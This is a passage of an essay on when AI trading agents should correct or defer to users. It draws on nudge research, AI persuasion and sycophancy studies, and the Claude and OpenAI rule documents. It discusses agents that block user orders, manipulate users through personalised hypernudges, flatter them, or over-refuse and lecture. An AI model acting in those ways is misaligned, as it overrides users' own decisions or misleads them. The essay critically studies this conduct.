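Hospitals might also extend the software's use to patients who can decide for themselves. One argument for the software is that relatives have a biased view of what the patient wants. But patients can be biased about their own treatment too, so the same argument could lead doctors to overrule someone who is awake and competent. To prevent this, a hospital would need to justify using the software by the patient's inability to decide, rather than by the software's greater accuracy.

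### The developer's commercial interest

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the machine and the person have no inherent conflict of interest, but a company's agent may have one. A broker that charges 0.5% a year earns £80 if £16,000 stays invested for a year at that value. When its agent blocks a sale, the broker collects the fee even if the user needed the money, while the user bears any £4,000 loss. A broker paid per trade has the opposite incentive and may prefer an agent that never questions an order.

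Human advisers have similar conflicts, but a company can test many versions of an agent on thousands of customers. If it keeps the version that retains the most money, the agent may become good at discouraging customers from selling without anyone intending it. Deference can also be profitable, since users may prefer an assistant that agrees with them. Outsiders should therefore look especially closely at corrections that make money for the developer, and at cases where the agent doesn't correct users and agreeing with them is more profitable.

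### One model for millions of people

A shared model can make the same error for all its users at once. Suppose 10,000 users have good reasons to sell on the same night. If each had a separate human adviser who wrongly stopped 5% of such sales, the number of users affected would almost always be close to 500. If all 10,000 instead used one agent with a 5% chance of a fault that blocks every sale, the average would still be 500, but all 10,000 would be affected on about one such night in 20 and none on the others. The calculation for a single order is the same in both cases, so it misses this risk.

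A software update could also change the advice that everyone gets. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times each whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. GPT-4o answered "yes" 41.5% of the time, and o1-mini 99.2%. A user whose app switched from one model to the other might not know about the change. But a developer can also fix a shared error for everyone at once, if someone notices it.

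Even good advice might make people's lives more alike. In *On Liberty*, Mill argues for different "experiments of living", because people learn which ways of life are worthwhile partly by seeing others try them. An agent trained on typical investors might question a user who wants to retire at 40 on very little, or one who sells everything to help a brother. The agent can correct a misread account balance without reducing variety, because that helps people do what they already want. It risks reducing variety when it corrects their goals or mistakes unusual goals for bad reasoning.

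The usual way of training chatbots may add to the problem. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) argue in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that developers lose minority preferences when they combine many people's judgements into one measure of a good answer. They suggest companies might personalise models to fit different values. An agent that knew a user planned to retire at 40 would have less reason to question a sale that fitted the plan, though it would need to notice if the plan changed.

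### What people say they want

The same study offers some evidence on whether people want an AI to correct them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 short descriptions of how an AI should behave, written by English-speaking online workers across 75 countries. Of the 282 people who mentioned AI that influences users or is biased, 265 (about 18% of the full sample) opposed it, 12 favoured it and 5 had mixed views. Some wanted the AI to "leave the decision to the human". Others worried about bias, which some blamed on companies, governments or religious bodies.

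The answers don't show whether the other 82% would accept correction, because nearly all of those people didn't mention influence. They were writing whatever came to mind, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale caution that people may leave out things they want. The 18% also combines two complaints, and someone who objects to political bias might still welcome a warning about an expensive sale. Sorting the answers took judgement, and two people who did it independently agreed only moderately.

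Only 5% of respondents asked for simple obedience, while 49% asked for truthfulness and 21% wanted the AI to help keep people safe. Some who disliked restrictions wanted to be able to override them after a warning. For the sell order, that would mean the agent tells the user what it knows, including anything they may not want to hear, and then sells if they still want to.

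## Choosing the form of the correction

Once an agent has reason to question the order to sell, it can do anything from asking what the money is for to blocking the sale. The table shows what each form of correction might look like at 11 pm, and the burden it would place on a user with a good reason to sell, such as a house deposit due on Friday.

| Form | What the agent says or does | Cost to a user who needs the money | How the user gets their own way |
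|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | "What do you need the money for? I'll sell either way if you still want to." | A few seconds, and perhaps having to mention a lost job | Repeats the order, with or without an answer |
| Inform | "Selling gives you £16,000. In spring you asked me not to let you sell in a panic. Shall I go ahead?" | Reading time, and the risk of being talked out of a sound sale | Says yes |
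| Delay | "I'll hold this order until noon tomorrow, then place it unless you cancel." | Any fall in the price before noon | Waits, but can't get tonight's price back |
| Change the default | Shows a confirmation screen with "Stay invested" already selected | Confirming too quickly, and learning later that nothing was sold | Selects "Sell", if they notice the box |
| Decline | "I won't place this order. You can sell from the Trade screen yourself." | The time it takes to sell by hand | Sells by hand |
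| Override | "I've blocked sales from this account until Monday." | Possibly the house | Can't, until the block ends |

Changing the default can do more harm here than a delay, even though it looks mild. Defaults normally apply to people who haven't chosen, such as new employees who never open the pension form, but this user has already chosen. If a pre-selected box leads them to confirm the opposite by accident, the agent has in effect cancelled their order, and they may not find out until the deposit is due. A screen that offers "Sell" and "Stay invested" with neither selected avoids this problem and takes one extra tap.

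How much a delay matters depends on details the agent can look up. If the fund trades once a day at noon, an order held until 11 am still goes through that day, but one held until 1 pm has to wait until the next. Declining an order becomes more severe as people rely more on agents, because someone who has never sold a fund by hand may need an hour to work out how. An agent that is going to decline should therefore do so at once and explain how to make the sale by hand.

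The forms also differ in how much the user can see. The user can see a question, though its wording can still push them towards an answer, as "Are you sure you want to lock in a £4,000 loss?" does. When the agent gives information, the user sees the facts it mentioned but not the ones it left out. When the agent sets a default, the user sees the selected option but may not realise that somebody chose it in advance. Agents have little excuse for hiding any of this, since the screen could add a line such as "I selected this because of the note you wrote in spring."

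### How well nudges work

Mild forms of correction are worth using only if they change some mistaken decisions. The largest body of evidence on this comes from trials of nudges. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis of more than 200 of these studies, with over two million participants. It sorts nudges into three groups: those that give people information, those that change how the options are structured, such as defaults, and those that help people carry out what they already intend, such as reminders.

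The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations (0.45 in the version first published). An effect of that size would raise the share of people choosing an option from half to about two-thirds. Defaults had the largest effect of the nine techniques, at 0.62. Mertens and colleagues also estimated that about 15% of nudges would backfire.

They warned that the average was probably too high, because researchers are more likely to publish trials that succeed. Suppose a nudge raises enrolment in a savings plan by 1.4 percentage points, and a researcher tests it on two groups of 50 people, about 20% of whom would enrol anyway. With groups this small, the difference has to reach about 16 points to be statistically significant. If journals print only significant successes, any published estimate of the nudge's effect will be more than ten times the real one.

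In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data. They averaged over several statistical models of how publication might have distorted the results, giving more weight to those that fitted the data better.

| Kind of nudge | What the agent might do | Average effect as reported | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
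| All | Any of the below | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Information | State the gain and loss in full | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Structure | Change the default | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Assistance | Remind the user of the note | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Any nudge about money | Any of the above | 0.23 | 0.00 |

An effect of 0.04 would raise a 50% share to only about 52%. The data on structure were too uncertain to show whether the average effect was zero. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got overall average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They too name defaults as one of the few nudges that may work reliably.

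Both reanalyses rely on guesses about unpublished trials. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoids much of this guesswork by including every trial, successful or not, run by two of the largest American nudge units, which are teams that test nudges for governments. It compares these 126 trials, covering 23 million people, with a separate sample of trials from academic journals.

The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 points in the journal trials, from about 26% to 35%, and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials, from about 17.5% to 19%. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small trials made worse. Most of the rest came from differences between the nudges. The 1.4-point figure doesn't cover defaults, because DellaVigna and Linos excluded trials of them.

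Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticises the sceptical reading because the corrections for publication bias assume that nudges' true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. About 91% of the published estimates are positive, so a model that centres the curve near zero implies that researchers found a great many harmful nudges and never published them. But the published results would look much the same if most nudges had small benefits and a few had large ones. Even in the models that put the average near zero, the nudges that help have an average effect of 0.26 to 0.44.

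That second range is less useful to a designer than it sounds, because it averages only the successful nudges, and nobody knows in advance which those will be. The reply is also weakest for financial nudges, the only group in which Maier and colleagues did not find evidence that effects varied from nudge to nudge. There is therefore less reason to think that a few financial nudges work very well despite the average of zero.

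A more basic objection is that averages like these combine results that have little in common. Replication Index explains that the largest effect in the collection, 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Customers who finished their main course all scored the maximum, so the scores hardly varied, and dividing by that small variation made an ordinary difference look enormous. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes a trial of text messages reminding people to go to bed. The messages had no significant effect overall, but the meta-analysis used only the result for the 20 White participants, who did sleep longer. In *Meaningless Means #2* (2022), the same bloggers also raise this objection to the 8.7-point figure.

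There is no good general figure for how much a reminder or a rearranged screen would help a frightened investor, so a broker would have to run its own trial. Until then, it is safer to assume the effect is small. The calculation in "When the AI should defer to the person" was based on a question catching half of all mistaken orders. If it caught 1.4% of them, it would save an average of £14 for each mistaken order, less than the £20 it costs to ask.

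The weakness of a reminder doesn't make the agent any more likely to be right about the order, and a block that works every time also stops every user the agent misjudges. Some people will favor a stronger form anyway, because Conly's complaint that nudges manipulate people and still let them ruin their lives is more convincing if nudges barely work.

### Teaching instead of steering

In 2017 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff contrasted nudges with what they call boosts. A nudge changes the situation so that people choose better with the abilities they have, while a boost improves those abilities. The lesson that taught Gigerenzer's gynaecologists to count cases instead of working with percentages is a boost, and they could keep using it with every later patient.

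The agent can't teach much at 11 pm, but on a calm day it could show the user how to keep a year's planned spending in cash, so that a fall in the market doesn't force a sale. It could also teach them to ask themselves whether they would buy the fund at today's price, which the agent might otherwise ask on the night. The user would keep these skills after moving to a different broker.

This suggests that we can tell the two apart by taking the agent away and seeing whether the improvement lasts. Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emotion Beyond Bias* that when interventions only rearrange choices or supply information, their effects tend to fade once the interventions stop, at least where people have to keep exercising self-control. They accept that this evidence comes from separate fields of research rather than from direct comparisons.

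Boosts are easier to defend against Mill's worry that people who never make their own decisions never learn to make them. They need the person's cooperation, so they are hard to carry out in secret, and a user who was right to sell loses nothing that night. But someone who has learned what to do while calm may not be able to do it when frightened. The choice of lesson also matters, because an agent that teaches people never to sell when the market falls is presenting its own investment rule as a skill. Brokers also have little commercial reason to train customers to need their agents less.

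### Choice engines

Sunstein (2024) is more hopeful about what AI can do for people's decisions. In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, he proposes AI systems that help consumers choose by making up for missing information and behavioural biases. He is especially concerned with "internalities", the costs that people impose on their future selves, such as a smaller pension after a panicked sale. Because people care about different things, he wants the advice to be personal and people to remain free to make the final choice.

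Personalized advice could fix a defect in ordinary nudges. Warning labels on sugary drinks, which Sunstein has discussed, have little effect on people with poor self-control and more effect on people who didn't need the warning and dislike it. Everyone sees the same label, but a choice engine could show no warning to the user with a deposit to pay, and show the user with 25 years until retirement how selling would affect their pension.

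In *Brave new world?* (2025), Sunstein goes further and considers engines that the law would authorise or even require. These might also take account of harm to other people, and nudge or oblige consumers to do the same. He accepts that the engines could have biases of their own, including kinds that humans don't have, and that companies could use them to exploit customers' mistakes, so he wants legal safeguards against deception and manipulation. Experiments have already shown that language models can have biases of their own.

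### Hypernudges

In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung had described the darker version, which she called a "hypernudge". Unlike a printed label, a hypernudge uses data about each person to change what they see, and keeps changing it as they respond. An agent would be using one if it learned that a user ignores charts but cancels sales when it mentions their daughter, and then mentioned her every time the market fell. It could discover this technique without anyone having planned it. Yeung doubted that such systems could be made legitimate just by telling people about them and getting their consent.

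In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) develops this kind of worry into a direct reply to Sunstein. Three of Koralus's objections apply to trading agents.

The first objection is that personalised nudges weaken accountability. When everyone sees the same warning label, people can discuss it and complain about it together, but users who each get different advice have no shared experience to object to. At the extreme, Koralus imagines a generic notice that the AI "may contain nudges in the public interest", which, like cookie banners, would give people little protection. Sunstein says that officials owe citizens transparency, so Koralus thinks personalised nudging fails by Sunstein's own standard.

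His second objection is that people learn from making decisions and seeing what happens. A nudge depends on somebody's model of how the world works, and that model can go out of date. Trusting the employer was a sensible habit when employees' pensions needed no decisions from them, but it became a bad one when pensions changed. If an AI filters most of a person's choices through one model, they have fewer chances to notice that it has stopped working. An agent that has steered its users through every market fall for ten years may leave them helpless in one that is different.

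Finally, Koralus asks whose agent the AI is. People don't usually pay for an assistant that shows them gruesome warnings they dislike, so he infers that many personalised nudges make sense only if someone other than the user controls the AI.

Sunstein's main defence against such attacks is that "both choice architecture and nudges are inevitable". Somebody has to decide how the confirmation screen looks, and any layout will influence some users, so it may as well help them. Koralus finds this argument insufficient. He replies that many ways of presenting a choice lead to about the same results, and that some effects shrink with experience. Practised traders, for example, are less prone to overvalue what they already own. He also objects to calling every layout "choice architecture", which he compares to calling the uncharted Amazon garden architecture. He thinks a layout designed to influence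 people differs from one that was not.

He is right that accidental influence doesn't justify deliberate influence. But he also concedes that people can't think about every choice they face, so some defaults have to stay, and someone has to pick them. On accountability, defenders of choice engines point out that a regulator could send thousands of invented customers through an engine and compare the advice they get, which is more than anyone can do with human advisers. This test would work less well for a system that keeps adapting to each real customer after the inspection.

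The third objection is much weaker when the user sets the agent's aims, because someone who wrote "Don't let me sell in a panic" has asked for a reminder even if it is unwelcome when it comes. The objection remains as strong when the broker sets the aims, and a user may find it hard to tell who set them.

### An agent that asks questions

Koralus would replace nudges with questions, on the model of a good philosophy tutor. The tutor makes sure that a student has faced the main difficulties with a view, but doesn't try to convert them, and a student may not even know what the tutor thinks. The aim is what he calls erotetic equilibrium, a state in which a person's judgement would stay the same whichever relevant questions they considered. ("Erotetic" means "to do with questions".)

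His example is a hungry person in a hurry who would order fish and vegetables from a nearby restaurant and stand by that choice on reflection. A banner announcing today's most popular dishes makes them worry about missing out, so they order something else. The banner gave them accurate information, but they wouldn't stand by the new choice if they thought about it.

For the sell order, the agent might ask, "What would you do with the cash if the fund rose 10% next week? And if you kept the fund and it fell another 10%?" A user who gives steady answers to both and still wants to sell has made their own judgement, even if the agent disagrees with it. This resembles Brandt's test of whether a desire persists after repeated exposure to the facts, but it takes only two minutes and the user decides what the result means.

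Questions can steer people too. An agent that asks only about missed recoveries is arguing for holding. Koralus accepts that a sophist can look like a philosopher, so he requires that the AI itself be seeking the truth, which a user can't easily check. Nobody can consider every question, as he also recognises, and two may be enough for a user deciding at 11 pm.

Koralus cites a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues as a sign that his goal isn't too ambitious. In it, conversations with an AI durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, which is encouraging evidence that a language model can help people correct mistakes. But the AI argued against the beliefs with facts, so it behaved more like an advocate than like the tutor Koralus has in mind. The experiment also dealt with false beliefs, and an order to sell isn't false in the way a conspiracy theory is.

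### When informing becomes manipulation

Letters and labels may change few decisions, but a conversation with a language model can change many more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of its four experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again.

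The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved them another 4.6 points. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans.

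In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6p, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3p.

The AI systems seem to have won because they said more. They wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense of whether their partner had made things up had almost no connection with how many of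 the partner's claims were wrong, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

These systems had instructions to persuade, and the participants were discussing public policy with a stranger. People may be harder to persuade about their own savings, especially if they have a deposit to pay. Even so, the results make it harder to rank corrections from mild to severe. An agent that sends a frightened user 37 reasons to stay invested is nominally only informing them, but it may prevent more sales than a delay would.

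Accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish informing from manipulating. "Falls like this have sometimes reversed within a year" is true, but it misleads if the agent leaves out that others took more than ten years. A fairer test is whether the agent would have mentioned the fact if it had favoured selling. The agent should also choose facts because they bear on the decision rather than because they tend to persuade this user. The reminder about the daughter would be relevant if the user had been saving to retire near her, but manipulative if the agent used it only because it had worked before.

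The agent could check whether the user would approve of its influence by explaining its message, for example, "I mentioned your daughter because you cancelled the sale last time I did." If the user would be angry to learn this, the influence lacks what philosophers call reflective endorsement, which is a person's approval of an influence after considering it with full knowledge of how it came about. If the agent would rather not send the explanation, it has good reason not to send the original message.

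A designer can also limit the agent's persuasive power by capping the length of its messages and how often it may object. A user can read and check three claims before deciding, but 37 are too many. The cap wouldn't make the agent neutral, since the restricted AI still matched some of the best debaters in the world.

Such limits matter more when the decision is hard to reverse, because its results can last after the persuasion has faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The AI's effect on a new donation was undetectable after about four and a half months, though the charity still had the money from the first. Similarly, a user whom the agent talks out of selling may return to their original view by spring, but they will already have lost the house.

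## What AI assistants are told to do and what they do

A broker can choose which corrections its agent makes, but the language model inside the agent already has tendencies from its training. Two large developers publish the rules they want their models to follow, Anthropic in its constitution for Claude (January 2026) and OpenAI in its Model Spec (last revised 29 October 2026). Robinhood lets customers choose between the two companies' models, so either set of rules could affect a real sell order.

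### Claude's constitution

Anthropic lists five things Claude should pay attention to when someone gives it a task. For the order at 11 pm, they might be:

- Immediate desires: the user wants the fund sold.
- Final goals: they may want a secure pension, or a house.
- Background standards: they presumably don't want the agent to touch their other accounts.
- Autonomy: the decision is about their own money.
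- Wellbeing: they may be frightened, and the sale may leave them poorer in old age.

Autonomy and wellbeing can conflict. Anthropic illustrates autonomy with a programmer who wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong. Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix the bug as asked. The example for wellbeing is a user who says their boss will fire them unless the code works. Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. Claude doesn't withhold the work in either example, which suggests that it should mention its worry about the sale and then carry it out.

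When someone asks for help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Anthropic also wants Claude to weigh their welfare against their autonomy, and generally to lean towards autonomy. Selling an index fund is legal and much less dangerous than many such activities, so the case for placing the order is strong if nobody else depends on the money.

Anthropic also wants Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing, and accepts only the kinds of reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and can rely on Claude for that. By the same standard, a user may be content never to place a trade by hand, but might feel differently if they could no longer get through a market fall without asking an AI what to do.

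Anthropic mostly prefers judgement to fixed rules because rules can't anticipate every situation, though it accepts that relying on judgement makes Claude's behaviour harder to predict and evaluate. It considers rules better in some conditions, including when errors would do serious harm and when there is reason to doubt the model's judgement. Both conditions may apply to an agent that trades people's savings, because a change of wording can easily alter a model's advice. A broker that uses Claude therefore has a good reason, by Anthropic's criteria, to add a fixed rule for large sales.

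### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI relies more on a ranking of instructions. The October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* puts the company's fixed rules first, then rules it can vary between products, then instructions from developers (the businesses that build on its models), then instructions from users, and finally guidelines. Users can override a guideline without mentioning it. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly permits swearing. OpenAI makes as many of its own instructions as possible guidelines, partly to "avoid being paternalistic".

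The fixed rules in that edition mostly concern catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, breaking the law and attempts to undermine the ranking. Losing money on a badly timed sale is none of these, so the user decides unless the developer has given other instructions.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains why the company doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society. This differs from a worry about paternalism because it concerns other people's interests as well as the user's. But a model that could ignore any instruction it thought harmful to society could presumably also ignore one it thought harmful to the user.

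The October 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec deals with paternalism more directly. Its five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Facilitating human agency is closer to a boost than to a nudge, because it means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

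OpenAI warns against two opposite failures in passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A model that follows instructions only literally, or tries only to please, is of little use in situations the user didn't foresee. The other failure is for the model to privately decide what someone "really" wants, which replaces their judgement with its own.

OpenAI lets the model consider what a user might want after reflection, but not act on that prediction as if the user had already decided. In its example, a user might later regret sending an angry email, and the model can point this out and help them think it over.

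This rule limits the role of informed preferences. An agent may use its guess about what the user would want when calm to decide which facts to mention, but it may not hold the fund on the basis of that guess. The rule also avoids much of the difficulty of inferring preferences from biased behaviour, because a wrong guess leads to an unnecessary remark rather than an unwanted trade. It doesn't settle how often the agent should make such remarks or how hard it should press.

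### Using what the agent knows about the user

An agent with a memory can draw on earlier conversations. OpenAI gives the example of someone comparing job offers who has previously said they want predictable hours. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the model may use that priority if it states the assumption and lets the person correct it. For the sell order, the agent might write, "In March you told me this money was for your pension. Is that still right?" A user who has since found a house to buy can say so in one line.

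In a second example, which thezvi reproduces, a user asks for chicken pad thai, and an old order confirmation in their email mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to mention the allergy and ask whether to add a note to the order. Ignoring the email is wrong, but so is adding the note without asking, because the user disclosed the allergy to a restaurant and not to the model.

An agent that finds a solicitor's email about a deposit should likewise ask about it before using it to explain the sale. Asking first would also have improved the guess that Dawn, the screenshot program, made about one man's cooking.

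As thezvi points out, the pad thai example is odd, since the dish normally comes with peanuts and someone with a severe allergy would be unlikely to order it. He also thinks many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The allergy case is also easy because nobody with an allergy wants a reaction, so the model only has to correct a possible oversight. There is no oversight to correct when a user is frightened but knows all the facts.

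### A standing instruction against sweets

The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec has a rule that bears on a user who tells an assistant "Don't let me sell in a panic" and later says "Sell everything." If two instructions from the same source conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. On a plain reading, "Sell everything" would cancel the earlier request in exactly the situation it was meant for.

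The new edition has a better rule, under which users can cancel an earlier instruction but must do so deliberately. According to thezvi, it gives the example of a user who has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse. If they later ask for a lava cake without mentioning that instruction, the model checks with them first, but if they ask for it "even though I told you not to", the model places the order.

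thezvi accepts this as a valid option but wants people to be able to tie themselves to the mast more firmly, with an earlier rule that at least makes an override considerably harder. This is a fair criticism. Someone might ask in advance for a delay until noon even if they cancel the note, and under OpenAI's rule a later message could presumably cancel the delay as well. The model would then refuse a form of self-control that the user had chosen on purpose.

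Developers can get around this because their instructions take priority over users'. A broker could offer an optional lock and write the delay into the model's instructions for every customer who switches it on. The customer could not then remove the delay with a message at 11 pm. This protects customers from their own impulses and from the model's guesswork, but they have to trust the broker to set reasonable conditions for ending the lock.

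### The broker's instructions

The table applies both sets of rules to the sell order. Some entries are inferences, because neither company discusses a sale of this kind.

| Situation | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| "Sell everything", with no earlier note | Voice any concern, then sell | Mention what the user may have overlooked, then sell if they still want to |
| "Sell everything", with the note in force | Use judgement, most likely by asking about the note | Check whether the user means to set the note aside |
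| "Ignore the note and sell" | Probably sell, since the decision is the user's | Sell |
| The broker requires a night's wait for large sales | Wait, if the requirement is a reasonable product decision, and tell the user | Wait, because the developer outranks the user |

The two companies mostly agree on this, and the bigger uncertainty is in the last row. Anthropic wants Claude to follow a business's reasonable product decisions without asking for a justification, but it forbids businesses to turn Claude against its users. Under that limit, an overnight wait that the broker announces in advance seems acceptable, while an instruction to frighten customers out of withdrawing money does not. Many cases fall between these. For example, a broker might tell the model to mention the long-term cost of selling before every withdrawal, which would inform some customers but also protect the broker's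 fees.

OpenAI gives developers broad latitude, partly because it expects those with overly restrictive rules to lose customers to competitors. Competition may discourage restrictions that customers notice, but Sunstein's argument about behavioural market failures suggests that it works less well against influence they don't notice. OpenAI notes that users may be unaware of a developer's messages to the model. It says it won't allow its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy, but someone still has to decide whether a particular reminder does either.

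### How well models follow the rules

Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as the documents describe, so the documents are a poor predictor of what an agent will do. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI repeated this admission when it published the new edition.

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models follow their developers' published rules. They split the rules into more than 100 statements about behaviour, generated prompts to test each one, and used AI models to judge the answers. They tested 16 models from six developers and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%.

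The tests used a developer's own models to judge whether its models had followed its rules. This is a minimal standard, since a model and a judge from the same company may share a misunderstanding. A failure is still informative, because the company can't easily blame it on an outsider's interpretation. The tests predate Claude's current constitution and the latest Model Spec, so the 20% figure doesn't apply directly to either.

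Rules are hardest to follow when they conflict, as respecting a person's decision and caring for that person do here. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 leading models' answers to more than 300,000 generated requests that force a choice between two legitimate values. The answers differed substantially in over 70,000 cases. Requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed were also much more likely to produce answers that broke OpenAI's rules.

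That is to be expected if the documents leave hard cases open. A model instructed to "give appropriate weight to wellbeing" has to consider the user's pension, but one model could add a sentence about it and another could argue for ten minutes. A broker that switched models might therefore change how its agent treats frightened customers without changing its own instructions.

### Agreeing too readily

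A model makes the opposite error when it doesn't question a choice it should question. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter users against the evidence or their interests. The best evidence of its effects on people comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026).

Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 models with people. The models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked posts where other members had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster about half the time.

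The team then ran experiments with 2,405 participants. Some read an AI's response to an imagined dispute, while others discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. People who received sycophantic responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those responses as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

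These effects concern what people intended shortly afterwards, not whether they later apologised. A quarrel also differs from a sale because it involves a second person whose side the AI hasn't heard. But an agent that replies "Good call, protect what you have" could similarly turn a doubtful impulse into a firm decision. If the broker then asked customers to rate the conversation, the broker might conclude that agreeing was good service.

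OpenAI made roughly this mistake with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It released the update on 25 April 2025, and users soon complained that the model praised almost anything they wrote. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

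The problem has outlasted that model. On 29 October 2026, the day the new Model Spec came out, OpenAI changed GPT-6 to reduce overly flattering language for people on its free and cheapest plans, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Less flattery doesn't necessarily mean less agreement, since an agent can stop saying "What a wise decision!" and still sell without mentioning the note.

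A friendly manner may be part of the cause. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer, and the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks such as giving medical advice and answering factual questions. The warmer models were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially when the user's message expressed sadness. A broker might reasonably want its agent to be gentle with a frightened customer, but that could be when a gentle agent is least likely to point out that the customer has misread their balance.

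The new Model Spec says that a user may ask for a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks the user wants to hear it. In an example that thezvi quotes, a user who once described themselves as a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, and the model should still report what both supporters and critics say. By the same rule, an agent shouldn't agree that a crash is coming just because the user has said they think so.

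### When conversations weaken people's judgement

Laboratory studies can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for it in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude in *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic study of what they call "disempowerment". A conversation has disempowering potential if it could lead the user to believe something false about the world, make value judgements that aren't authentically theirs, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

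An AI can do all three by agreeing or by correcting. At 11 pm, it might confirm a rumour that the fund is about to close. It might keep telling a user that a responsible parent would never sell, until they adopt a standard that isn't really theirs. Or it might write every message and place every trade for someone who would have acted differently after thinking it through themselves.

Severe cases were rare.

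| What the conversation could distort | Severe cases | Roughly how many in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1,150 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 710 |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 250 |

Milder cases were much more common, and conversations about relationships and personal life had more problems than average. At a rate of 1 in 1,300, a million conversations with a broker's agent on the night of a market crash would still include about 770 severe distortions of belief. The real rate could be higher or lower, because most of the conversations in the study weren't about money and few took place in a crisis.

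The figures are also less reliable than they look. Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to classify the conversations, which protected users' privacy but may have led to errors that people would have caught. They mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. Deciding whether a value judgement is authentic also requires some idea of what the person would think in other circumstances, which is as hard for a researcher to work out as it is for a trading agent.

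Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with disempowering potential. Ratings were lower than usual when the transcript suggested that a user had already acted on a distorted value judgement, or had sent words the AI had written and regretted it. But users who seemed to have taken on false beliefs and acted on them still gave high ratings, perhaps because they hadn't discovered the mistake.

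That pattern is a problem for any developer that trains on ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It is also one reason to doubt that a user's later approval proves a correction was right.

### Refusing and lecturing

Models also err by being too cautious. Anthropic writes that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'", and it wants Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. It objects to needless caveats, refusals based on unlikely harms, and moralising when nobody asked.

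Refusals are easier to count than lectures. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) built *OR-Bench* to measure how often models turn down requests that sound dangerous but aren't. They had language models rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones on the same subjects, and collected 80,000 of the harmless versions. They then tested 32 models on these requests and on harmful ones.

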